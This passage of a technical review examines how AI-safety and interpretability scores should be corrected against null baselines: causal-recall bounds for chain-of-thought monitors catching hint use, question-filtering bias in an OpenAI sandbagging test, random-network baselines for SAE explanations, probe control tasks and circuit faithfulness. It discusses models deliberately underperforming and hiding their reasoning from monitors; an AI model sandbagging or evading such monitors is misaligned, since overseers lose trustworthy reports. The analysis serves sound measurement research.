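The right-hand side is adjusted sensitivity. The left-hand side counts only the flags left over if the monitor flagged every answer the hint didn't cause, a share 1 − R of the total. If the monitor had flagged 40 of the 60 answers, 30 of those flags could have been on answers the hint didn't cause, leaving 10 for the 30 answers it did cause. The monitor's causal recall would be between 33% and 100%.

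R is only the minimum share of answers caused by the hint, so the proof must also cover higher true shares. A higher share narrows the range. If the hint had caused 45 of the 60 answers, the monitor with 40 alarms would have caught between 25 and 40 of them, or 56% to 89%, which is within the original bounds.

Fu and colleagues prove that every value between the bounds is consistent with the rates researchers can observe, so the range would remain even with unlimited runs. The bounds meet only in special cases, such as when the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint. R is then 1, and causal recall equals sensitivity. OpenAI derived equivalent bounds in a research note on October 20, 2026, and Fu and colleagues say they found theirs independently.

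They suggest calculating the score twice, once with each bound. This deals with blind monitors. With the lower bound, a monitor that flags runs at random with probability q scores

max(0, (q + R − 1) / R) × (1 − q)

which is highest when q is 1 − R/2, where it equals R/4. At R = 0.5, the best blind monitor's score falls from 0.5 to 0.125.

But the lower bound also penalizes good monitors. If the hint never moves the model away from the hinted answer, a perfect monitor, which flags every hint-caused answer and nothing else, has a sensitivity of exactly R.

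| R | Best blind monitor, upper-bound score | Best blind monitor, lower-bound score | Perfect monitor, upper-bound score | Perfect monitor, lower-bound score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

When R is 0.5 or less, the lower-bound score ranks a blind monitor above a perfect one. The perfect monitor's lower-bound score exceeds anything a blind monitor can get on the upper-bound version only when R is above 0.625. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing hints that point to answers the model would almost never give by itself. In 2026, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used hinted answers that models gave only 0.9% of the time without the hint. If models gave such an answer 60% of the time with the hint, R would be 0.985.

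The definition of causal recall leaves out some cases that a developer might care about. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a model follows a correct hint on 80% of runs, but would have answered correctly without it 25% of the time. The hint therefore changes the outcome on only 60% of runs. On the other 20%, the model uses the hint but would have been right anyway. A monitor that flags these runs is correctly reporting that the model used the hint, but causal recall gives it no credit.

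Fu and colleagues needed the bounds because they were training models to make their reasoning easier to monitor. They trained each of three models with three methods and tested the results with three monitors. The upper-bound score improved in all 27 combinations and the lower-bound score in 26. The largest gain was for Mistral Small 3.2, whose upper-bound score rose from 46 to 76 out of 100 and lower-bound score from 37 to 62. The two scores were less than 15 points apart in every combination, so the bounds were fairly tight on average.

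Results on individual tasks were less clear. For one model on logic puzzles with hinted answers, training raised the upper-bound score by 12.45 points and lowered the lower-bound score by 6.22. A change in R could produce this pattern. If sensitivity stays at 50% while R falls from 0.9 to 0.7, adjusted sensitivity rises from 0.56 to 0.71 and the lower bound falls from 0.44 to 0.29. In that case, training would have made the model less responsive to hints without changing how often the monitor raised an alarm.

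Causal recall could fall even when both scores improve, because the scores are only bounds and the true value lies somewhere between them. Fu and colleagues make the same point and describe their results as improvements in measured monitorability.

### Hints that only seem to work

All these formulas apply only when the hint raises the rate of the hinted answer. If p₁ is no higher than p₀, there may be nothing for the monitor to detect. Researchers therefore leave out questions where the hint appears to have no effect, but they must judge this from a limited number of runs.

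OpenAI runs each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. At first it kept every question on which the hinted answer was more common with the hint. If the hint had no effect and the model gave the hinted answer 30% of the time either way, about 44% of questions would still be kept by chance. In a test of 1,000 such questions where the hint worked on only 100, about 400 of the others would also be kept, so the hint would have had no effect on four fifths of the questions kept.

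The score is unstable on those questions. Suppose 10 of 30 hinted runs and 9 of 30 unhinted runs give the hinted answer, so R is 0.1. A monitor that flags one of the 10 gets an adjusted sensitivity of 1, while a monitor that flags none gets 0, even though flagging none is correct when the hint had no effect.

Guan and colleagues found that this had distorted one of OpenAI's own results. In a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately gives wrong answers, monitorability appeared to drop late in a training run because the monitor was marked down for failing to find sandbagging that wasn't there. By then the prompts had almost stopped having an effect, and many of the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes that didn't match the answer the prompt had suggested. The drop would have been alarming if it had come from the model learning to hide what it was doing.

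Keeping only questions with a statistically significant effect, meaning one more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, introduces a new bias if the same runs are used to select the questions and calculate the score. Suppose a hint raises the rate of the hinted answer from 30% to 40%, so the true R is 0.25. If 9 of the 30 unhinted runs give the hinted answer, at least 17 of the 30 hinted runs must give it for the question to pass, although the expected number is 12. If the question passes, its estimated R will therefore be at least 0.47. Adjusted sensitivity divides by R, so it will be too low.

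OpenAI now splits each question's runs at random. It uses 60% of them, 18 with the hint and 18 without, to decide whether the question passes, and calculates the score from the other 12 and 12, so chance differences in the first group don't affect the score. In the 1,000-question example, about a dozen of the 900 questions with no real effect would pass, compared with 400 before. If fewer than 10% of the questions pass, OpenAI doesn't report a score. Under these rules, the later stages of the sandbagging test no longer have enough valid questions, and the apparent drop disappears. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* uses the same 60% split.

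The split doesn't remove all the bias. OpenAI still drops a question if the second group of runs shows no positive effect, so the remaining estimates are slightly too high when effects are weak. A dozen runs is also a small number for estimating R. The rule is strict enough that a hint that truly raises the rate of the hinted answer from 30% to 60% would pass a little less than half the time.

Other studies use looser filters. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* leaves out tests in which the intervention changed behaviour on fewer than 5% of questions. Fu and colleagues ran each question eight times with the hint and eight times without, and kept the questions on which the hint seemed to have any positive effect. With so few runs, some questions pass by chance. If a model gives the hinted answer 30% of the time with or without the hint, the question would still pass about 39% of the time. When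 comparing two models, they used only questions that passed for both, which removes some of these chance passes. They also repeated the evaluation four times.

### Comparing one model with another

The stricter filter leaves few questions. In August 2026, researchers who had worked with OpenAI's released code reported the average share of questions that passed for three DeepSeek models on three sets of hinted questions. They calculated the averages by repeating the filtering 100 times on resampled runs.

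| Questions | 7B model | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (90 competition maths problems) | 20% | 19% | 24% |
| GPQA (445 graduate-level science questions) | 17% | 16% | 16% |
| MATH (500 maths problems) | 5% | 3% | 3% |

None of the MATH results should be reported under OpenAI's 10% rule. On AIME, about 20 questions passed in each repetition, though not always the same ones. For the 14B model, seven questions passed in all 100 repetitions and another 21 in only some.

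Each model is therefore scored only on the questions where hints worked on it, so the questions differ between models. If one model scores 0.8 and another 0.6, the first may reveal more in its reasoning, or the hints may have worked on questions where influence is easier to spot. Stronger hints would increase the number of questions that can be scored, but the same hint may not sway every model.

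Fu and colleagues score both models only on questions that pass for both, which makes comparisons fairer but the sample smaller. If 16% of the GPQA questions pass for each of two models and the two sets are unrelated, only about 11 questions will pass for both. The overlap should be larger in practice, since some questions probably make any model easier to sway.

R can differ between models even on identical questions, and the score changes with R. Suppose that, for every model, a monitor catches 60% of hint-caused answers and wrongly flags 10% of all other runs, and that hints never cause a model to avoid the hinted answer.

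| R | Causal recall | Upper-bound score | Lower-bound score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

All the models' reasoning reveals hints equally often, but the model most influenced by hints appears hardest to monitor on the upper-bound score and easiest on the lower-bound score.

This matters because developers use such scores to track models over time. Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI will report them for future reasoning models and has added them to the published documentation for several older ones. The post *astra is hard to monitor* quotes a drop that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. That drop comes from evaluations that include more than hint tests, so a change in R is no reason to dismiss the whole drop. But for the hint tests, readers would need each model's R and the share of questions that passed to know how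 much of a fall came from the reasoning.

If developers published the underlying rates, readers could also calculate a score that doesn't depend on R in this way. Let f be the share of hinted runs with another answer that the monitor flags. Then

(sensitivity − f) / R

is 0 for any monitor that flags hinted runs without regard to the hint's influence, including the one that flags every mention of the hint. For the monitor in the last table it is 0.5 in all three rows, which is its causal recall of 0.6 minus its false-alarm rate of 0.1. It has the same form as the chance-corrected version of balanced accuracy.

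This score requires the extra assumption that the monitor flags hinted answers the model would have given anyway as often as it flags other answers. The assumption fails if, for example, a model tends to remark that the hint agrees with its own conclusion. The monitor would then flag those answers more often, and the score would be too high. The bounds from Fu and colleagues don't need this assumption, but with weak hints they are often too wide to be useful. When R is close to 1, the model would have given few of the hinted answers anyway, so the assumption hardly matters and the bounds are narrow.

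## Can scores for neuron and feature explanations tell real from random?

Many common scores for neuron and feature explanations can't tell real from random. Some hardly change when researchers replace a correct explanation of a neuron with one that is twice as broad, because most neurons and features respond to few inputs. Some are about as high for a network with random weights as for a trained one.

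### How researchers score an explanation

A neuron is a single unit of a network, and an explanation is a short text naming a concept, such as "pets", that is meant to describe which inputs make the neuron active. To score an explanation, researchers run many inputs through the network and record when the neuron is active. People or a language model then label which inputs contain the concept, and a metric compares these labels with the neuron's activity. The explanation works like a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the concept is present, with the neuron's activity as the true label.

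*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. In the example, a "pets" neuron is active on the dogs and the cat.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of the neuron's active inputs that contain the concept. Precision is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that contain the concept and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal", and precision is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat". IoU is the only one of the three measures that is higher for "pet" than for every other concept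 here.

Researchers often check an explanation by showing people the inputs that activate a neuron most and asking whether the explanation fits them. This measures only recall, so for a neuron that responds to pets, "animal" would score as well as "pet".

### Deleting labels and adding false ones

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests of the metrics. Both start from the correct concept for a neuron. The missing labels test deletes each of the concept's positive labels with a probability of one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds incorrect positive labels at random until the number of positive labels has doubled, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both tests, and even a fall of just over 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 counts. A metric passes if its score falls for more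 than 90% of neurons in both tests, on both real neurons and simulated ones that match their concept perfectly.

The middle columns show what a perfect explanation's score of 1 would become in each test for a neuron that is active on 100 of 100,000 inputs. The last two columns show how often Oikarinen and colleagues found a large enough drop in score among real neurons in vision and language models.

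| Metric | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels | Real neurons with a fall: missing | Real neurons with a fall: extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 95.6% | 99.5% |
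| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Pearson correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Of the 18 metrics, only the last five in the table passed. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, and cosine similarity is correlation without first subtracting each list's average.

Accuracy fails because 99.9% of the inputs have neither the concept nor an active neuron, and these inputs dominate the score. AUROC fails the extra labels test for a similar reason. Half of all the labels are false, but these 100 false labels are among 99,900 inputs on which the neuron is inactive, so the false-positive rate rises only from 0 to 0.1%. If the neuron were active on 20% of inputs, doubling the labels would lower AUROC to 0.875. In the simulations, every metric except recall passed the extra labels test for neurons active on more than 10% of inputs.

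Kappa wasn't among the 18 metrics, but in this example it would fall to 0.67 in both tests. Critics consider kappa's dependence on prevalence a fault when it is used to compare raters. That dependence is useful here because it keeps the many empty inputs from hiding mistakes about the few that aren't empty.

The choice of inputs can make a good metric unreliable. To save money, many researchers score an explanation on a "top-and-random" sample. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version with 25 inputs from the 0.2% that activate the neuron most and 25 chosen at random. For the neuron in the example, the random 25 would include one of the false labels only about 2.5% of the time, so an explanation that is twice as broad would usually look perfect. With this sampling, correlation fell for only 60.3% of real neurons in the extra labels test.

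Passing both tests doesn't make a metric good. Oikarinen and colleagues also measured how well each metric separates correct explanations from incorrect ones for neurons whose function is known, on a scale where guessing scores about 0 and perfect separation scores 1. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87. F1 and IoU, which always rank explanations in the same order, scored 0.81. That is hardly better than precision, which scored 0.80 even though it fails the missing labels test. Recall scored 0.67.

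The five metrics that passed also differ in the scores expected by chance. If a neuron is active on half of all inputs and an unrelated concept is present in half, the expected correlation is 0, but the expected IoU is 0.33, and F1, cosine similarity and AUPRC are all expected to be 0.5. When both the neuron's activations and the concept are rare, all five are close to 0. So only correlation needs no further correction when researchers compare rarely active neurons with frequently active ones.

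### Control tasks for probes

A metric can pass both label tests and still give a high score to an explanation of a neuron in an untrained network, because the explanation may be true. If the neuron happens to respond to the word "papers", then "the word papers" is an accurate explanation. Testing whether a score reflects anything the network has learned requires a null baseline.

Researchers faced this problem earlier with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A probe might predict whether each word in a sentence is a noun or a verb. High accuracy could mean that the network represents grammar, or only that the probe has memorised which words are usually nouns.

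Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the representation encodes or the probe's own ability to memorize a tag for each word. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. If "dog" was assigned "adverb", it was an adverb in every sentence. They sampled the random tags with the same frequencies as the real ones, so the base rates matched. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

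| Probe on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 | 0.63 |

The two probes do about equally well on the real task, but the larger one does nearly as well on the control task, where the labels are random. The last column, which isn't from the paper, applies the general correction formula with the control task as the null baseline. It shows a smaller contrast between the probes because the larger one already scored 92.8% on the control task, which left little room for a higher score on the real task.

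Control tasks can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because the word is easier to identify there.

Selectivity compares a probe's accuracy with a baseline from a different task, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, is too generous in saying that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes" a property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, where the best strategy is pure memorisation. A probe's score on the control task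 therefore doesn't measure how much of its accuracy on the real task came from memorisation.

The control task can also penalise a probe for reading information that the network represents. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe had 74.5% accuracy on the control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task, which made it the least selective of the probes compared. A baseline that used a random model gave the opposite result. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. This assumption is wrong because the activations reveal which word is present, so a probe that reads the word's identity well will also do well on the control task.

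Researchers can design a control to test for a specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a chain of thought into another run would succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising only the position. One control gave every activation at a given position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other information. All 50 probes in the main results beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

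### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

SAEs need the same kind of check, since a large dictionary will contain some features that look meaningful. In the usual test, which resembles the one for neurons, one language model explains a feature from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the explanation to predict which other texts will activate it.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

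- the ordinary trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place (a token is a word or piece of a word, and its embedding is the list of numbers that represents it at the input)
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with each token's embedding replaced by fresh random noise every time the token appeared

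The last version, the control, is a trained network given meaningless input. Its explanations scored near chance, so the scoring method doesn't give everything a high score. In many settings, however, the three random networks scored about as well as the trained network with meaningful input. The SAEs often reconstructed their activations about as well too.

Much of the result arises because a random network still receives ordinary text. The word "papers" always enters with the same embedding, and random weights turn it into the same recognisable pattern, which an SAE can find. One feature from an untrained network was active on "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics shoes. Its explanation began with "Nouns denoting people who train others" and went on to units of measurement and acronyms. AUROC, the score that Heap and colleagues reported, fails to penalise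 such a broad explanation when the feature is rare. But a metric that passes both label tests wouldn't solve the problem, because the accurate explanation, "the word trainers", would score highly on any such metric.

The scores did differ in some settings. Explanations of the random networks scored relatively low for the smallest Pythia models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that found differences between trained and random models. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that explanation scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one, and a later study found that SAEs extracted much more structure from models trained on chess games than from random ones.

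The clearest difference was in how many tokens a feature responds to. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 if all of a feature's activity falls on one token and rises as the activity spreads over more of them. In the trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random networks, it stayed lower and did not grow in this way. Entropy alone can't measure a feature's quality, because it was also consistently high in the control with meaningless input. The trained models differed from the controls in having some features with both high entropy and good explanations.

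Defenders of SAEs made a similar point soon after the paper appeared. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one reply argues that single-token features are the easiest to explain and that all the random-network features sampled in the paper's appendix were single-token. In another, a commenter blames the evaluation method and bets that features from random networks are much worse. The thread also quotes 2023 work by Anthropic, in which researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for the random model's other features.

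This is a good defence of SAEs but not of the scores. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is no evidence that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing. The defenders' explanation supports that claim, because if easy single-token features can raise the average, a high average doesn't show whether a dictionary contains any harder ones.

The problem also occurs outside language models. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) trained SAEs on a model that analyses particle collisions, with two null controls. One used the same network with random weights. The other used the trained network's activations but shuffled each of their 128 coordinates separately, so each coordinate kept its range of values but lost its relation to the others. Standard quality metrics didn't separate the trained model from either control.

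### Freezing part of the SAE

A random network shows what an SAE can find when the model has learned nothing. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse, keeping the trained model and preventing part of the SAE from learning. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which stores one direction per feature and adds up the active ones to rebuild the original activations. They built three baselines:

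- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting point must stay at 0.8 or more.
- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine what activates each feature are random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

They report that these baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Interpretability is the accuracy with which a language model predicts, from a feature's explanation, which of 100 texts activate it. Half of the texts do, so guessing would get 0.5. Sparse probing measures how well a single feature can classify texts by properties such as sentiment or language, where guessing also gets 0.5. In causal editing, researchers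 swap feature values to make the model change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, but not others, such as the language spoken there.

With the best baseline as the null, the trained SAE's corrected scores are only 0.23, 0.10 and −0.04, but the best baseline was not the same for every metric. These results are for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Causal editing |
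|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. No baseline matched the trained SAE on every metric. The frozen decoder came close on probing but was far behind on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the opposite.

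Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the other comparisons don't show that the scores were equal.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured the noise in these benchmarks by rerunning each one on the same SAE with different random seeds. For a difference between two single runs to be reliable, it had to be at least 0.035 on single-feature probing and 0.016 on interpretability. By that standard, the headline gap of 0.03 is too small to trust for probing but large enough for interpretability, although the two papers tested different SAEs and scored interpretability differently.

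Causal editing needs its own null baseline. Its score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and about 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5. One of the frozen SAEs failed completely, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of 0.500, but still scored 0.485 on editing. On Gemma's layer 19, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the baselines 0.49 to 0.51. These scores match because neither group did noticeably better than an edit with no effect. Layer 12 is the only one of the three layers where the trained SAEs clearly beat 0.5, so almost all the evidence from editing comes from that layer.

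### What each baseline rules out

When the decoder is frozen, learned directions can't explain a high score. But interpretability and probing scores depend only on which texts activate a feature, which the trained encoder determines. A high score on either therefore shows that features can score well without learned directions, but not that a feature with random activity would do as well.

The frozen encoder is a better null for the interpretability and probing metrics, because its random weights determine what each feature responds to. It did worse on both. Only about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. On probing, it kept about 62% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, compared with 87% for the frozen decoder. So these metrics partly distinguish learned from random activity. The 62% is still high, probably because the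 encoder's random weights are applied to a trained model's activations, which already contain information about sentiment and language.

The soft-frozen decoder is the hardest to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of its 73,728 directions could reach a given feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵, and conclude that its good scores can't come from finding the right directions. That conclusion holds if "reaching" a feature means pointing exactly along it. But a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has turned by 37 degrees, and can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that starting point. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore align a soft-frozen direction with a feature far more closely than chance would, without the direction counting as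 a match.

Korznikov and colleagues also raised the required similarity between each direction and its starting point to 0.95, which limited the direction's similarity to any feature at right angles to that starting point to at most 0.31. The editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. A small amount of learning therefore seems to be enough for most of the score. This is a real weakness in the metrics, but it doesn't show that random directions are enough.

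Non-random baselines can also be informative. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) builds a dictionary without training, directly from the matrix that a language model uses to turn its final activations into next-token predictions. On Gemma 3-4B, this dictionary kept 92% to 100% of a trained SAE's above-chance probing accuracy. The matrix is part of the trained model, so the result doesn't test whether the model learned the concepts, but it does show that a good probing score is weak evidence for the value of training an SAE.

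### Tests with known features

Researchers can check the metrics more directly with artificial data, where they know the true features. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated each data point by adding about 20 of them. They trained four SAE designs, each with the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. They counted a true feature as recovered if some direction in the SAE had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

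When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, recovered 43%.

Base rates make this less surprising. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. Given the frequencies in the simulation, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of the times any feature is active, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct the data fairly well while missing nearly every rare feature. That may be acceptable for compressing data, but not for finding a rarely active feature linked to deception in a model.

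In the other half of the experiment, all features were equally common, so frequency can't explain the results. The same three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found three out of 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. High explained variance therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the true features. TopK's success doesn't show that it finds them in real models, since its frozen versions also remained competitive on Gemma.

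Sparse probing did better in a similar test. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features and compared their benchmark scores with how closely their directions matched the true ones. The rank correlation was 0.82 to 0.87 when the probe used 16 features to detect combinations of true features. It was 0.49 for single true features, where almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 despite wide differences in quality. Probing scores can therefore reflect an SAE's quality even when a frozen baseline scores nearly the same, but they may not separate good SAEs from very good ones.

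### Scores that do separate trained from random

Trained and random models do differ in how often the same features reappear when researchers train the SAE again. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2 from different random starting points. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. When they repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, a far smaller share of features reappeared consistently, although explanation scores could still be high.

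The null baseline for this measure is easy to estimate. With 768-dimensional activations, as in the smallest GPT-2, the closest of 16,384 random directions to any given direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.14, far below 0.7. Average similarity, when used without a threshold, needs an explicit comparison with random dictionaries. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that, with limited training, SAEs' reconstruction of activations could seem to have stopped improving while the similarity between their dictionaries was within 1.5% of that between random dictionaries.

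However, stability can mislead in both directions. The dictionary built from GPT-2's or Gemma's prediction matrix would be perfectly stable because it doesn't depend on a random starting point. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features, taken together, span much the same part of the activation space in every SAE, so a feature that fails to reappear may still be one of several valid ways to describe something real.

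A feature that represents a meaning should stay active when someone expresses that meaning in other words. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-2. In the largest SAE, features active on at least half of inputs stayed active on paraphrases 95.6% of the time. Rare features, active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, stayed active 58.5% of the time.

These two figures have very different null baselines. A feature active at random on 90% of inputs would also be active on 90% of paraphrases. If common features were typically active that often, their corrected score would be (0.956 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9), or 0.56. The corrected score for rare features is between 0.56 and 0.58, so base rates could explain the entire apparent gap. If common features were typically active on half of inputs, their corrected score would be 0.91 and most of the gap would remain.

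The researchers also found that when they let each SAE use 128 features at a time instead of 32, the share of rare features that stayed active fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. Chance accounts for at most 5 points of either figure, so base rates can't explain the drop. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so anyone choosing an SAE by its reconstruction would have picked the one with the least reliable rare features.

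## What should a circuit's faithfulness be compared with?

Researchers should compare a circuit's faithfulness with that of the fully ablated network and with that of other circuits of the same size. The usual score already includes the first comparison. For the second, researchers often use random circuits, but these are so easy to beat that beating them is weak evidence that a circuit is right.

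### How the test works

A language model consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each word. Connections called edges carry each component's output to later components. Researchers can specify a circuit by its components or its edges. To test the circuit, they ablate everything else and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

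A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI). After "Mary and John went for a walk, and John gave an apple to", a model should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the usual way to normalise such a measurement:

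faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated model) / (full model − fully ablated model)

This formula is the general correction for chance, with the fully ablated model as the null baseline and the full model as the maximum. Ablating only the circuit and applying the same formula to the rest of the model gives a score called completeness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it helps with the task.

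### The null depends on the ablation

Zero ablation sets a component's activity to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's activity on another prompt. Here are invented figures for one circuit in a model with an average logit difference of 3.0.

| Ablation | Fully ablated model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
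| Zero | 0 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0 | 2.1 | 0.70 |
| Resample, from a prompt with the names swapped | −3.0 | 2.1 | 0.85 |

With zero or mean ablation, the fully ablated model gives the same output for every prompt, so its logit difference averages 0 if each name is correct equally often. With resample ablation, it gives a high-confidence wrong answer, the one that fits the prompt that supplied the replacement activations. The circuit does equally well with mean and resample ablation, and only the null differs. Zero and mean ablation have the same null, but the circuit does worse when the components around it are set to zero than when they are set to their average activity.

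The faithfulness of real circuits can vary even more with the ablation method. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model must produce the target. The four larger models had accuracy above 92%, and with resample ablation each of their circuits kept at least 80% of its model's accuracy. With mean ablation, circuit accuracy was only 14% to 68%, and with zero ablation the larger models' circuits fell to near chance.

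Resample ablation had two advantages here. The researchers had used it to find the circuits, and it preserved a lot of information. The replacement prompt differed from the original only in the last five words, so components outside the circuit still passed on the correct activity for the first 16 words, including the target.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, faced the same problem at OpenAI and chose mean ablation. They trained small models on Python code with most weights fixed at zero, which makes circuits easier to trace. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 with everything else frozen at its average over the training data. The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. When they instead ablated the circuits and kept the rest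 of the model, performance dropped severely.

Each task has two possible answers, and guessing between them at random gives a loss of 0.69. If the loss counts only those two answers, the target of 0.15 is 78% of the way from guessing to a perfect loss of zero. The researchers fixed the target loss in advance, so the circuits should be compared by size. Their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar training loss.

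Gao and colleagues acknowledge limits to this validation. Causal scrubbing, a stricter method, requires that performance not suffer when a supposedly irrelevant component is set to any value it takes on real data. In early tests, they found this much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They argue that mean ablation is more likely to underrate a circuit than to overrate it. They also found it much easier to get good scores by copying activity from a paired prompt, but the resulting circuits were incomplete. In one task, both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so the test could not detect the part of the model that copies the name.

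### Scores above 100%

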